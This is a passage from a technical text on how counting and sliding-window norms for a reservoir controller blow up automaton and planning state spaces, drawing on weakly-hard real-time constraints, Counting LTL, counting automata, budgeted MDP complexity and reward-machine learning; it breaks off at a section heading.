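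An NFA can detect violations with far fewer states. It guesses on some low day that an offending window begins, then counts the days and the low days in that window. If it drops a guess as soon as the window has too few days left to reach *k* + 1 low days, it has *k*(*n* − *k*) + 2 states, which is 202 for *n* = 30 and *k* = 10. The deterministic automaton has about 150,000 times as many because it has to track all the guesses at once. As with the registration norm, a planner cannot avoid those states by using the NFA, because the right day to begin the window depends on days that have not happened yet.

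### The same rule in real-time systems

Engineers of real-time systems know the same constraint as N2, with missed deadlines in place of low days. A hard real-time system may never miss a deadline. *Weakly hard Real-Time Systems* introduced a less strict class, which may miss deadlines to a clearly specified degree, such as a maximum number within a window of a given number of invocations.

Later work applies the constraint to other events. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) counts the time intervals in which no job finishes, so that the constraint is meaningful however the system handles late jobs. Wu, Bai and colleagues use the constraint to limit faults in a system's inputs in *Efficient System Verification with Multiple Weakly-Hard Constraints for Runtime Monitoring*. Neither change affects the number of states, which depends only on the limit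 and the length of the window.

Published automaton sizes also provide a check on the formula. De Maeyer, Hermanns and Maggio (2026), in *Over-approximation of weakly-hard constraints for control systems verification (Extended)*, consider a limit of 2 missed deadlines in any 300 consecutive jobs. They put the smallest automaton at about 45,000 states, and the formula gives 300 choose 2, which is 44,850. The software package WeaklyHard builds minimal automata for such constraints, and its documentation includes a three-state example that requires at least one met deadline in any three. This allows at most two misses in any three, so the formula gives 3 choose 2, which is 3.

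De Maeyer and colleagues call the size of these automata a notorious impediment to verifying control systems, even though a limit of 2 is about as strict as such a constraint gets. For a fixed limit *k*, the number of states grows roughly as *n*ᵏ, so a long window needs many states even when misses are rare. They use a smaller, approximate automaton that accepts all the permitted traces but also some forbidden ones.

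Vreman, Pates and Maggio describe the package in *WeaklyHard.jl* (2022) and report that earlier tools had trouble with this case of sporadic misses. They also handle several constraints at once, using cases where one constraint dominates another. For example, a system that misses at most 2 deadlines in any 300 jobs also misses at most 2 in any 100, so the shorter window doesn't need its own automaton. Before compiling several thresholds on the same event, an author should look for limits that the others already imply.

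### What changes when the norm contains numerals

An automaton for a limit of *k* has *k* + 2 states, which is exponential in the length of the norm, because writing the number *k* takes only about log *k* symbols. For example, "at most 1,000,000" contains seven digits, or 20 if the number is in binary, but its automaton has 1,000,002 states. The automaton is small compared with an LTLf formula that contains *k* + 1 nested copies of `low`, but people do not write limits that way.

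When a threshold applies to a sliding window, the number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the norm. In LTLf, the norm "at most *k* low days in any *n*" can be built from statements of the form "at least *c* of the next *p* days are low", each of which refers to the corresponding statements for *p* − 1 days. This takes about *n* × *k* distinct subformulas, and the automaton is at most exponential in that number. If *n* and *k* are written in binary, the norm has a length of about log *n*, but its automaton can need close to 2ⁿ states. For "at most 500,000 low days in any 1,000,000", the number of states in the smallest automaton has more than 300,000 digits.

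The automata are the same in either notation, so the length of a norm written with numerals doesn't indicate the size of its automaton. A designer can add a zero to a limit without noticing that the automaton has become ten times larger, or far more than ten times larger for a window.

### Counting LTL

*Counting LTL* (Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet, 2010) adds counts to temporal logic by attaching a constraint *C* to the *until* operator. The formula φ *until*[*C*] ψ is true if ψ holds today or on some later day, φ holds on every day before that one, and the days before it satisfy *C*. In *C*, #χ is the number of those earlier days on which the formula χ holds. The constraint compares a weighted sum of such counts with a constant, as in `2·#low + #empty ≤ 9`, or combines such comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". The weights are positive whole numbers; allowing subtraction makes the logic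 undecidable.

One of their examples concerns two processes that compete for a shared resource. The formula `always (request1 implies eventually[#access2 ≤ 5] access1)` requires that process 1 gets access after every request and that process 2 gets it at most five times in the meantime. The reservoir norms are just as short. Since the logic describes infinite traces, let endless days that are not low follow the season:

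- N1: `not eventually[#low > k] true`
- N2: `always not eventually[#true ≤ n and #low > k] true`

In the second formula, `#true` is the number of days that have passed, because `true` holds every day. The formula forbids any stretch of at most *n* days with more than *k* low days.

Laroussinie and colleagues evaluate such a formula day by day by extending the rule for carrying obligations over to tomorrow. They check which of the counted formulas hold today and lower the constant in each comparison accordingly. For N1 with *k* = 2, the forbidden formula is `eventually[#low > 2] true`. A low day turns it into `eventually[#low > 1] true`, a second turns it into `eventually[#low > 0] true`, and a third makes the condition trivially true, so the season has broken the norm. The automaton for N1 therefore has four states, one for each of the three formulas and one for the violation.

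Each counted event lowers a constant, and a constant can be lowered only finitely many times, so the unfolding always ends. Every formula of counting LTL therefore has an equivalent in ordinary LTL, but the counting formula can be far shorter. If the largest constant is *M* and a constraint contains *m* comparisons, the unfolding can produce about *M*ᵐ different constraints. Laroussinie and colleagues could not show that translation into LTL always requires an increase this large.

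Some growth in the LTL formula is provably unavoidable. Suppose a norm forbids *k* low days between one refill of the reservoir and the next. A violation is a stretch of days without a refill that contains *k* low days, which counting LTL can describe with one counting operator. Any LTL formula for this property has temporal operators nested at least *k* − 1 deep, so the nested copies of `low` are hard to avoid in LTL for a count that restarts. The proof relies on a theorem by Kousha Etessami and Thomas Wilke about this kind of property and does not cover a total like N1 that never restarts. The smallest automaton for the refill norm still has only *k* + 1 states, since it counts low days up to *k* − 1 and returns to zero at each refill.

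#### Alternating automata and the price of overlapping counts

Laroussinie and colleagues translate their formulas into alternating automata. Like a nondeterministic automaton, an alternating automaton can choose one of several next states, but it can also start several runs at once and require all of them to succeed. Each counting operator contributes at most (*M* + 2)ᵐ states. For N2 with *n* = 30 and *k* = 10, *M* is 30 and *m* is 2, so the bound is 32² = 1,024. The deterministic automaton has 30 million states because `always` starts a new count every day and a single state has to record all of these counts, which the alternating automaton runs separately. In general, making an alternating automaton deterministic can cause a further doubly exponential increase in the number of states.

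Counting LTL is also harder to reason about than LTL. For LTL, satisfiability (whether any trace satisfies the formula) and model checking (whether every run of a given system satisfies it) are both PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that they are as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input. For counting LTL, both are EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory may have to grow exponentially.

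The hardness proof encodes a computation on 2ⁿ memory cells as a trace that lists the contents of every cell at each step. To check the computation, a formula has to compare each cell with the same cell one step later, which is about 2ⁿ positions further along the trace. A binary numeral expresses this distance in about *n* symbols. The proof uses only constraints of the form `#true = k`, so exact distances alone are enough to make the logic this hard.

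Satisfiability and model checking are PSPACE-complete again, even with binary constants, in a restricted version of the logic. In this version, a constraint may join comparisons only with "and", and the comparisons must be all upper bounds or all lower bounds on the counts. Several copies of one requirement may be pending at once with different constants, but the strictest copy implies the others, so an algorithm needs to store only that one. The formula for N1 above belongs to this version. The formula for N2 does not, because it joins an upper limit on days to a lower limit on low days. Of two pending copies of N2, the one with more days left may also need more low days, so neither implies the other.

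Lodaya and Sreejith, in *LTL can be more succinct*, reach PSPACE in a different way. In their logic a count always starts at the beginning of the trace, so N1 becomes `always (#low ≤ k)`. An algorithm needs to store only the current value of this count, which takes about log *k* bits even though *k* + 1 values are possible. They remark that practitioners already know a binary counter adds little overhead to a model-checking procedure. Counting LTL lacks this advantage because its counts can start on any day and overlap. This overlap also makes N2 much larger than N1.

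PSPACE results are of limited use to a planner. They apply to algorithms that answer a yes-or-no question and generate states only as needed. A planner that computes a separate decision for every state must process all of them.

Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2012), in *Counting CTL*, study the same kind of constraint in CTL, a temporal logic about the possible futures of each state. One example is a plant that needs a check every 10,000 cycles, with a warning from 9,900 cycles and an alarm at 10,100. They consider unfolding such rules into ordinary temporal logic impractical, even when the constants are small. They mention adding counters to the model instead, but object that this changes the system being verified and becomes difficult when the rule counts complex temporal formulas. The first objection is weaker for norms, because compiling a norm already places a separate machine beside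 the environment, and that machine could contain the counters.

### Counters as variables

A counting automaton has a finite set of control states and some counters, each with a fixed maximum. Its transitions can compare counters with constants, reset them, or increase them. Its configuration is the control state together with the current counter values. N1 needs only two control states, "live" and "violated", and one counter. On a low day, the automaton adds one to the counter if it is below *k*, and otherwise moves to "violated". The description has the same length for every *k*, except for the digits needed to write *k*. Because the counters are bounded, an ordinary finite automaton can recognise everything that such an automaton can.

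Many norms have a small nondeterministic counting automaton that is easy to write. Making it deterministic without turning each counter value into a separate state is harder. *Succinct Determinisation of Counting Automata via Sphere Construction (Technical Report)* (Holík, Lengál and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this and applies it to searching text with regular expressions, patterns in which `.` stands for any letter, `*` for any number of repetitions and `{k}` for exactly *k* repetitions.

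Their running example is `.*a.{k}`, which matches a text if exactly *k* letters follow some *a*. In other words, the letter in position *k* + 1 from the end is an *a*. The smallest DFA has 2^(k+1) states, because any of the last *k* + 1 letters may turn out to be the one that matters. A nondeterministic counting automaton needs two control states, *q* and *r*, and one counter *c*:

- In *q*, it can read any letter and stay. When it reads an *a*, it can also move to *r* and set *c* to 0.
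- In *r*, it reads any letter and adds 1 to *c*, as long as *c* is below *k*.
- It accepts in *r* if *c* equals *k*.

Suppose the text begins with *aab* and *k* is large. One possible run is still in *q*, one is in *r* with *c* = 2, and one is in *r* with *c* = 1. Another *b* raises the two values of *c* to 3 and 2. The subset construction would treat the sets of runs before and after this *b* as two different states, and every further *b* would add another.

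The sphere construction keeps the structure of the set but replaces its numbers with variables. Both situations have the form "in *q*, or in *r* with *c* = *p*₀, or in *r* with *c* = *p*₁". Holík and colleagues call this form a sphere and use it as a control state of the new automaton, with *p*₀ and *p*₁ as its counters. A single transition that reads *b* and adds 1 to both counters replaces the chain of states. Reading another *a* leads to a sphere with a third counter, which starts at 0. When a counter reaches *k*, its run cannot continue, so the next letter removes that counter.

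The method merges counters that have the same value, because otherwise the construction could keep adding counters forever. A counter in the example can take only the values from 0 to *k*, so at most *k* + 1 counters can remain after merging, and the method discards any transition that would lead to more. For `.*a.{k}` the resulting automaton has *k* + 2 control states, one for each possible number of counters from 0 to *k* + 1. With *k* = 1 it has three control states, while the smallest DFA has four states. With *k* = 30 it has 32 control states and 31 counters, while the smallest DFA has 2,147,483,648 states.

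Holík and colleagues also give a faster version for patterns that repeat only single letters or classes of letters. All the counters for one repetition increase together, so they stay in order and the automaton has to test only the largest. If the pattern says "up to *k* repetitions" instead of "exactly *k*", the automaton can keep only the smallest value, much as the restricted counting logic needed only the strictest copy. For a given number of control states in the original automaton, the size of the result grows only polynomially with the limits, which is not guaranteed in the general version.

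They tested the faster version on 2,361 regular expressions with counting, most of them from network intrusion detection systems and a public library of patterns, and allowed one minute for each. The ordinary method, which unfolds the counters and then applies the subset construction, ran out of time on 238 patterns, and the new method on 110. Neither method was reliably better, since 48 patterns defeated only the new one and 176 defeated only the ordinary one. The other figures cover the patterns that both methods finished:

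| | Mean number of states | Median number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic counting automaton | 241 | 13 |
| DFA from the subset construction | 4,543 | 41 |
| The same DFA after minimisation | 385 | 29 |

Most of the difference in mean size disappears once the DFAs are minimised, so the counting automaton for a typical pattern is about half the size of the DFA. For a few patterns the reduction is much larger. One from an industrial scanner for leaked data contains repetitions of up to 800 and up to 53 letters. Its DFA has 200,132 states, or 65,193 after minimisation, while the counting automaton has 12 states and 2 counters. The method can also reduce the number of states by adding counters, and for some patterns it multiplied the number of counters by several hundred.

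#### Registers that hold sets

The deterministic automaton for `.*a.{k}` still grows with *k*, because it has a separate counter for every *a* that might be followed by exactly *k* letters. Counting-set automata store a set of numbers in one register, so the same small automaton works for any *k*. For this pattern, the register holds the distance of each recent *a* from the current position. Every new letter adds 1 to all the numbers and deletes those above *k*, and a new *a* also inserts 0. The text matches if the largest number is *k*.

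A program can add 1 to every number in a set in one operation if it keeps the numbers in a sorted list with an offset, a single number to add to all of them. It then only has to increase the offset by 1, and the largest number is always at the end of the list. *Fast Matching of Regular Patterns with Synchronizing Counting (Technical Report)* (Holík, Síč and colleagues, 2023) extends this technique, which an earlier algorithm introduced, to all regular expressions in which counted parts do not contain other counted parts. The number of control states does not depend on the limits. An explicit DFA for the same expression can be doubly exponential in the expression's length, because the limits are written in decimal.

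Fast matching also requires that a text made of *n* repetitions of the counted part never begin with a text made of *n* + 1 repetitions, a condition Holík, Síč and colleagues call synchronizing. When it holds, the time per letter does not depend on the limits. In their collection of expressions, 99.6% of the non-trivial cases without nested counting met the condition. Programmers wrote these expressions to search text, and thresholds for agents may well look different.

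N2 shows why. The small automaton that guesses an offending window needs two counters in each run, one for the days and one for the low days. After two low days in a row, one run has counted 2 days and 2 low days, and another has counted 1 of each. If one register holds the day counts {1, 2} and another holds the low-day counts {1, 2}, they don't record which values belong together, so they would also allow a run with 2 low days in 1 day, which is impossible. Holík, Síč and colleagues exclude such automata by requiring that every combination of the stored values can occur, a property they call Cartesian.

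N2 does have a deterministic counting automaton, which uses the ages from the derivation above. It has two control states and *k* counters, which hold the ages of the last *k* low days. Each counter starts at *n* and never exceeds it. On a low day, the automaton checks what the oldest age was the evening before. If that age was below *n*, the norm is broken. Otherwise the automaton discards it, adds 1 to the others and stores the new low day with age 1. For *n* = 30 and *k* = 10, ten numbers between 1 and 30 replace 30 million states, and a monitor can update them in no noticeable time.

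The automaton still has at least 30,045,015 live configurations, because the Myhill–Nerode theorem applies to configurations as well as states. A planner that computes a separate decision for each combination of environment state and norm status must handle every configuration that can arise.

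## The product with the environment and the cost of planning in it

The product of an environment with |*S*| states and *m* automata with |*Q*₁|, …, |*Q*ₘ| states has at most |*S*| × |*Q*₁| × … × |*Q*ₘ| states, so each further norm multiplies this maximum by the number of states in its automaton.

Suppose the reservoir controller must obey N1 with *k* = 2 and must also avoid two low days in a row. A product state is a triple (*s*, *c*, *r*), where *c* counts the low days so far and *r* is the length of the current run. From (*s*, 1, 0), pumping at full rate leads to (*s′*, 2, 1) with probability 0.3 and to (*s″*, 1, 0) with probability 0.7, where *s′* is the environment state after a low day and *s″* the one after any other day. Both automata read the same label, and each has exactly one next state for it, so (*s*, 1, 0) has exactly as many successors as *s* has in the environment. The number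 of transitions therefore grows by the same factor as the number of states. Value iteration, the standard planning algorithm, repeatedly recomputes the value of every state from the values of its successors, so the time for one sweep also grows by that factor.

Suppose the controller now has five norms of type N1, all with *k* = 9 and each about a different event: low days, spills, late deliveries, pump failures and noise complaints. Each automaton has ten live states and a violated state. If any breach counts as failure, all combinations that contain a violated state can merge into one, which leaves 10⁵ live combinations plus one. With 10,000 environment states, the product has about a billion states. Storing an 8-byte value for each takes 8 GB. With two pumping rates and two possible outcomes for each, a single sweep goes through four billion transitions.

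The violated states can be merged only if nothing matters after the first breach. If the controller should still obey the other four norms after breaking one, all 11⁵ = 161,051 combinations have to stay separate, and the product grows to 1.6 billion states.

### How much of the product is reachable

A planner needs only the states reachable from the start. With the two norms on low days, for example, a run of one low day cannot occur while the count is zero, so only five of the six live combinations are reachable.

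The saving is much larger when the events are closely linked. Suppose the five norms concern five marks on the same gauge, each lower than the last. A day below one mark is also below every higher mark, so the count for a lower mark cannot exceed the count for a higher one. Only 2,002 of the 100,000 live combinations satisfy this condition, so the product shrinks from a billion states to about 20 million.

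When events are independent, the environment rules out few combinations of counts. If all five events can happen on any day, each count can have any value from 0 to 9 after nine days, whatever the other counts are. Including the date in the environment state rules out high counts early in the season, but over 90 days this removes only about 9% of the combinations of date and counts.

Measured model sizes are closer to the bad case. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2016) compares several models of communication protocols and distributed algorithms with their unfolded versions. Unfolding a model takes its product with a counter, copying its states for each value of a running cost. The maximum size is therefore the number of original states times the number of cost values. The unfolded model of a protocol in which seven computers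 compete for a line had 44.7 million states, about 95% of the maximum. That of a consensus protocol with four processes had 53.9 million, about half the maximum. Expecting only a small part of the product to be reachable therefore requires a specific reason, such as the nested marks on the gauge.

### Whether a cleverer encoding could avoid the growth

A planner can ignore the running count and minimise the expected cost, which linear programming does in polynomial time, but this shortcut can considerably reduce the chance of compliance. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives an example with a budget of 5. A first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The controller then chooses between a safe action, which costs 3, and a gamble, which costs 1 or 6 with equal probability.

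After a first cost of 1, the safe action brings the total to 4, which is within the budget. After a first cost of 3, the safe action exceeds the budget, while the gamble succeeds half the time. A policy that uses the running cost to choose between them therefore stays within budget with probability 3/4. Any policy that ignores the running cost succeeds with probability 1/2, including the one with the lowest expected cost, which always takes the safe action.

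The policy therefore depends on the running cost, but a planner might still find it without listing a state for every value. Haase and Kiefer study how hard this is in the worst case. Their problem has the following ingredients:

- The environment is a known MDP with finitely many states. Each transition has a cost, which is a whole number and never negative.
- Every policy reaches a final state with probability 1, and costs stop there. A season that ends meets this condition.
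- The policy can see the running cost.
- The condition on the total cost *x* combines inequalities of the form *x* ≤ *B* using "and", "or" and "not".
- Costs, limits and probabilities are in binary.

Haase and Kiefer prove that it is EXP-complete to decide whether some policy satisfies the condition with at least a given probability. An algorithm can solve this problem in time exponential in the length of the input, and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with such an algorithm. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either.

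The hardness proof needs both an upper and a lower limit on the same total, because it starts from countdown games, in which two players move along a graph with numbered edges and one of them tries to make the sum equal exactly *T*. For a budget alone, "cost at most *B*", Haase and Kiefer prove only that the problem is PSPACE-hard, and they leave open whether it is EXP-hard. The EXP-completeness does extend to a budget combined with a quota, for example whether the controller can be certain of delivering at least *U* units of water at a cost of at most *C*. Many norms take this form in practice, since a controller with a limit usually must also complete a task.

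In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved a stronger result for a single upper limit, but for a different question. They asked whether a given first action is optimal for reaching a target within *H* steps. Each step adds 1 to the total, and *H* is the upper limit on that total. With *H* in binary, this problem is EXP-complete. The result does not directly settle the case that Haase and Kiefer left open, because it compares two actions instead of comparing a probability with a given number. The probabilities in such comparisons can have exponentially many digits. Balaji and colleagues' question is arguably more relevant to a planner, which has to choose actions.

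These theorems show that no encoding, whether it uses counters, decision diagrams or any other method, can make exact planning polynomial in the number of digits for every environment. They leave other possibilities open, such as letting planning time grow with the value of the limit instead of its number of digits. Haase and Kiefer point out that an algorithm can stop tracking the cost once it exceeds the largest limit, so planning takes time polynomial in *B*. A single norm with *k* = 9 needs ten live copies of the environment, which is rarely a problem.

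A dated season is another favourable case. If the environment state includes the date, no state can recur, and Haase and Kiefer show that the problem is then PSPACE-complete. Their hardness proof for this case uses transitions with very large costs. Under N1, each low day costs 1, so the total cannot exceed the number of days and the product stays small. The number of days does not bound a total shortfall in millimetres, so a limit on that total may make the product large. The theorems concern exact answers in the worst case, so a particular environment may be easier, and an approximate planner may be fast.

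### Several thresholds with separate probabilities

The five norms all have small limits, so their billion states come from the number of norms instead. In *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) prove that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether a policy can reach each of *q* sets of states with a required probability, even when every required probability is 1. As a norm, each set is a duty to do something at least once, and its automaton has only two states. Planning can therefore be hard even when all the numbers are small, because the planner has to run many small automata at once.

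Their main subject is the percentile query, which sets a separate probability for each threshold. The town might require at most 3 low days with probability 0.95 and at most 20 spills with probability 0.8. For a query with *q* constraints, the planner must find a single policy such that, for every *i*, the total *xᵢ* stays within its limit *vᵢ* with probability at least *αᵢ*. This differs from requiring a high probability that all the norms hold together. A season with too many low days can still satisfy the norm on spills, so the planner cannot merge all the violated states. For the five norms, it would need the product with 1.6 billion states.

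Setting a separate probability requirement for each norm can force the controller to choose at random. Suppose that one course of action satisfies the first norm and breaks the second, another does the reverse, and the town wants each norm to hold with probability at least 1/2. Either course alone always breaks one norm, so it fails the requirement. Choosing between the two with equal probability at the start meets both requirements, although every season still breaks one norm. Randour and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that such queries need randomised policies. A town that dislikes this outcome can instead set a requirement on the probability that both norms hold together.

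When costs cannot be negative, Randour and colleagues answer the query by unfolding the MDP. Each node records the environment state and the running totals. Once a total has passed its limit, its exact value no longer matters, which keeps the unfolding finite. With limits *v*₁, …, *v*_d on *d* totals, there are up to (*v*₁ + 2) × … × (*v*_d + 2) combinations of totals for each environment state. The time is polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the size of the query, which includes the number of constraints and the digits of the limits.

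Several constraints on one total take much less computation than constraints on different totals. If the town wants at most 3 low days with probability 0.5 and at most 9 with probability 0.95, one counter sized for the larger limit is enough for both. The seasons that meet the stricter limit are a subset of those that meet the looser one, and Randour and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for sets of targets nested in this way. An author can add a second limit on low days with little extra computation, while a limit on spills multiplies the size of the product again.

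If costs can be negative, no algorithm can answer all such queries, even with only four totals and a required probability of 1 for each. Randour and colleagues prove this by using the totals to simulate a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose halting problem is undecidable. Two totals, *c* and −*c*, represent each counter, and random branches penalise a policy that deviates from the machine's program. The unfolding fails here because a total that has passed its limit may later return within it.

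### Solving the product one level at a time

When totals can only grow, the product for a single budget divides into levels, one for each amount of budget left, and no transition leads back to a level with more budget. A planner can therefore solve the level with the least budget left first and work upwards.

For N1, let *V*ᵣ(*s*) be the highest probability of ending the season within the norm, starting from environment state *s* with *r* more low days allowed. Then

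*V*ᵣ(*s*) = max over actions *a* of the sum over *s′* of *Tr*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × *W*(*s′*),

where *W*(*s′*) is *V*ᵣ₋₁(*s′*) if the day was low and *V*ᵣ(*s′*) otherwise. At the end of the season *V*ᵣ is 1 for every *r* ≥ 0, and *V*₋₁ is 0 throughout, because it stands for the violated state. To compute level *r*, the planner needs only the values of level *r* − 1, and it can delete all earlier values. The time still grows with the limit, since the planner has to solve every level.

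The calculation also produces a best action for each state at each level, and the controller needs all of these actions later. The planner never reads them again, so it can write them to disk as it goes. If the norm limits an amount instead of a number of days, one day can use many units of the budget. The planner then has to keep as many past levels as the largest number of units a day can use, or replace each multi-unit step with a chain of single-unit steps, as Hahn and Hartmanns do.

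Hahn and Hartmanns developed three algorithms based on this idea:

- *Modified value iteration* copies the values from the previous level and then runs ordinary value iteration within the current one. It has to iterate because an environment without dates can go round in circles without incurring any cost.
- *Scheduler enumeration* lists the ways of choosing actions between one unit of cost and the next, and turns each into a single transition. One step then always costs one unit, so every level takes a single sweep.
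- *State elimination* reaches the same form by removing the states between two costs one by one and redirecting their probabilities.

The tests of the algorithms ran on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory and a 30-minute limit. Costs in the models were units of time or events, such as coin tosses or waiting periods. In the table below, the time for the unfolded model covers only its construction, not planning. The times for the two algorithms exclude construction of the original model, which took at most 9 seconds in these cases.

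| Model | Budget | Original states | Unfolded states | Time to unfold | Modified value iteration | State elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for a line, 7 computers | 229 | 206,000 | 44.7 million | 273 s | 6 s, 127 MB | 2 s, 409 MB |
| Retransmission of 64 frames | 630 | 0.4 million | 206.9 million | 826 s | 17 s, 137 MB | 205 s, 14.1 GB |
| Consensus, 4 processes | 2,653 | 41,000 | 53.9 million | 365 s | 37 s, 62 MB | 4 s, 224 MB |
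| Collision avoidance, small | 3,695 | 96,000 | 191.1 million | 1,097 s | 23 s, 66 MB | 4 s, 190 MB |
| Collision avoidance, large | 8,219 | 2.7 million | not finished | over 30 min | 1,270 s, 606 MB | 211 s, 3.8 GB |

Scheduler enumeration is missing from the table because it was almost never the best choice, and it ran out of time on the small collision-avoidance model. State elimination is often the fastest, but it can create a huge number of transitions. In the retransmission model, it raised the number of individual outcomes from 0.5 million to 153.7 million, which explains the 14.1 GB of memory. Modified value iteration never needs more memory than it takes to answer the same question without a budget. But with ten computers competing for the line, the original model already has 22.2 million states, and none of the three algorithms finished.

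The budgets in the table are much larger than most limits on low days. Hahn and Hartmanns chose them as the points at which the probabilities stopped changing noticeably. The large collision-avoidance model took about 0.15 seconds per level, so a limit of 9 would take a second or two. A single calculation also gives the answer for every smaller limit, so the town could see how the chance of compliance rises from a limit of 0 to 9 before deciding which limit to write into the norm.

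With several norms, the levels form a grid that has one cell for each combination of remaining budgets. The five norms with *k* = 9 give 100,000 cells, each as large as the environment. A planner can go through the grid in order of the first budget and keep only the current slice and the one before it. Each slice contains 10,000 cells, so the two hold 200 million values, which take 1.6 GB instead of 8 GB. The saving is modest because the method removes only one of the five factors from the memory and doesn't reduce the time. Quatmann and Katoen (2020), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards*, cite two papers by Hartmanns, Junges, Katoen and Quatmann on MDPs with several cost bounds: *Multi-cost bounded reachability in MDP* (2018) and *Multi-cost bounded tradeoff analysis in MDP*.

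### Learning a value for every pair

All these methods require the transition probabilities. An agent that learns with a reward machine needs neither the probabilities nor an explicit product, but it still has to learn about every pair of environment and machine states. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *u*, *a*) of the long-run reward for taking action *a* in environment state *s* and machine state *u*. After a step to *s′* and *u′* with reward *r*, it moves this estimate towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *u′*, *a′*), where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the next action *a′*. Each step changes only one estimate, and with the five norms and two pumping rates there are two billion estimates.

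Most of this experience would be redundant, because the count does not affect how the water behaves. Toro Icarte and colleagues exploit this with counterfactual updates. After each step from *s* to *s′*, the agent takes every machine state *u*, works out the next machine state and reward that would have followed from it, and uses them to update *Q*(*s*, *u*, *a*).

For example, a reward machine for N1 with *k* = 2 might give −1 for a breach. If the controller pumps at full rate on a morning with no low days so far, and the day turns out low, plain Q-learning records only a harmless move from count 0 to count 1. Counterfactual updates also record a harmless move from 1 to 2 and a breach from 2, with its penalty. The agent therefore learns that full pumping is dangerous at a count of 2 before it has ever reached that count.

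The updates are valid because each imagined step has the same probability as the real one. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that, when the agent stores its estimates in a table, the method converges to an optimal policy under the usual condition that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The agent has to know the machine and detect the events correctly. It learns nothing about environment states it has not visited, so if very low water occurs only after many low days, the agent still has to reach very low water to learn what happens there.

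In their experiments, counterfactual updates beat plain learning on the product in every domain. In one task, a simulated robot with six joints had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. With counterfactual updates, it averaged nine laps by the end of training. Without them, it did no better than a random policy even after 30 million steps of training, which took more than three days. In a second task, the robot had to reach a distant point by way of four others, and only the last brought a large reward. Counterfactual updates helped much less there. Some runs reached the end in 120 steps, but the results were unreliable.

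Toro Icarte and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the imagined steps produce a reward. In the first task, the robot often reaches one point while trying to reach the other, so a step that gives no reward in the current machine state would have given one in another. In the second, only reaching the last point gives a reward, whichever machine state the agent imagines. N1 resembles the first task, because every low day is a breach when the agent imagines it at a count of *k*. This suggests that counterfactual updates should suit limits on totals, although the experiments did not include such limits.

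The method reduces the number of steps in the environment but increases the computation for each step, since the agent makes one update for every machine state:

| Experiment | Plain learning on the product | With counterfactual updates |
|---|---|---|
| Office grid, one task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s |
| Office grid, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s |
| Crafting game, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min |
| Moving balls, one task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h |
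| Moving balls, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h |

For a robot, or a reservoir with one decision a day, experience is far scarcer than computation, so the extra computation is worthwhile. But the amount of computation grows with the number of machine states. Under the five norms, each day would trigger about 100,000 updates, so a learner would have to update only a sample of the counts, or use a neural network that takes the counts as inputs and can generalise across them. Toro Icarte and colleagues used such networks for the moving balls and the robot, where the proof of convergence no longer applies.

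## Thresholds with no fixed bound, and machines that store a number

Each count in the five norms stops at nine, so their product is finite, even with a billion states. N3 requires that low days never outnumber the other days so far. Its count has no limit, because a long run of days that aren't low can build up a lead of any size. To use this lead, a controller has to keep track of its size.

### Why no finite automaton decides N3

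The surplus is the number of other days minus the number of low days, and N3 holds as long as it never falls below zero. Suppose two histories have complied so far, one with surplus *s* and one with a larger surplus *t*. If *s* + 1 low days are added to both, the smaller surplus drops to −1, which breaks the norm, but the larger one drops to *t* − *s* − 1, which is at least zero and still complies. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a deterministic automaton for N3 must therefore be in different states after the two original histories.

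A run of *s* good days gives a surplus of *s*, so every whole number occurs as a surplus and needs its own state, which is more states than any finite automaton has. An automaton with *m* states must reach the same state after two of the *m* + 1 histories of 0, 1, …, *m* good days, and it then gives a wrong verdict on some trace of at most 2*m* days. No LTLf formula can express N3 either, because every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA. If the season has a fixed length, the surplus cannot exceed that length, so a finite automaton is enough for that season.

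### Averages and budgets that carry over

N3 is the same rule as "at most half of the days so far were low". Other fractions lead to the same result. If at most 10% of the days so far may be low, each low day needs nine good days to balance it, so the balance rises by 1 on a good day, falls by 9 on a low day, and must never be negative. Two different balances can be separated by appending good days until the smaller one is one short of a multiple of nine, then low days until it reaches −1. The larger balance is then still at least zero.

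A limit on the average shortfall works the same way. If the average so far may not exceed 2 cm, a day with a shortfall of *x* cm changes the balance by 2 − *x*. These norms require infinitely many states because they cover every day so far. A finite automaton, though possibly a large one, can check an average over the last 30 days, since that average stays within 2 cm exactly when the sum stays within 60 cm.

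Budgets that carry over have the same problem. Suppose the town allows three low days a month and lets the controller save unused ones. Every month without low days adds three to the balance, so the balance has no upper limit. If the town lets the controller carry over at most six days, the balance never exceeds nine. With a label that marks the start of each month, the automaton needs only 11 states, ten for the balances from 0 to 9 and one for the violation. Such a cap changes the norm, but many real allowances already have one.

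### A large limit, an announced limit and no limit

It is easy to confuse a limit that is merely large, a limit that becomes known only when the season starts, and a comparison between two quantities that both keep growing. All of them involve counting, but they have very different automata:

| Norm | Finite automaton |
|---|---|
| At most 1,000,000 low days | 1,000,002 states |
| At most *k* low days, where the town announces a *k* of up to 1,000,000 on the first morning | 1,000,003 states are enough |
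| At most *k* low days, where the town may announce any whole number | none |
| Low days never outnumber other days (N3) | none |

An automaton can handle an announced limit without a separate copy of N1 for each *k*. It can store the number of low days still allowed, which combines the limit and the count. It needs one state for each such number, a start state and a violated state.

If the town may announce any number, no single finite automaton covers all seasons. But once the town has announced *k* = 9, the number of low days still allowed can only fall, so a planner that starts after the announcement can treat the norm as N1 and needs only ten live states. Under N3 no such bound ever appears, because every further good day raises the surplus.

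### One counter, and what a second one costs

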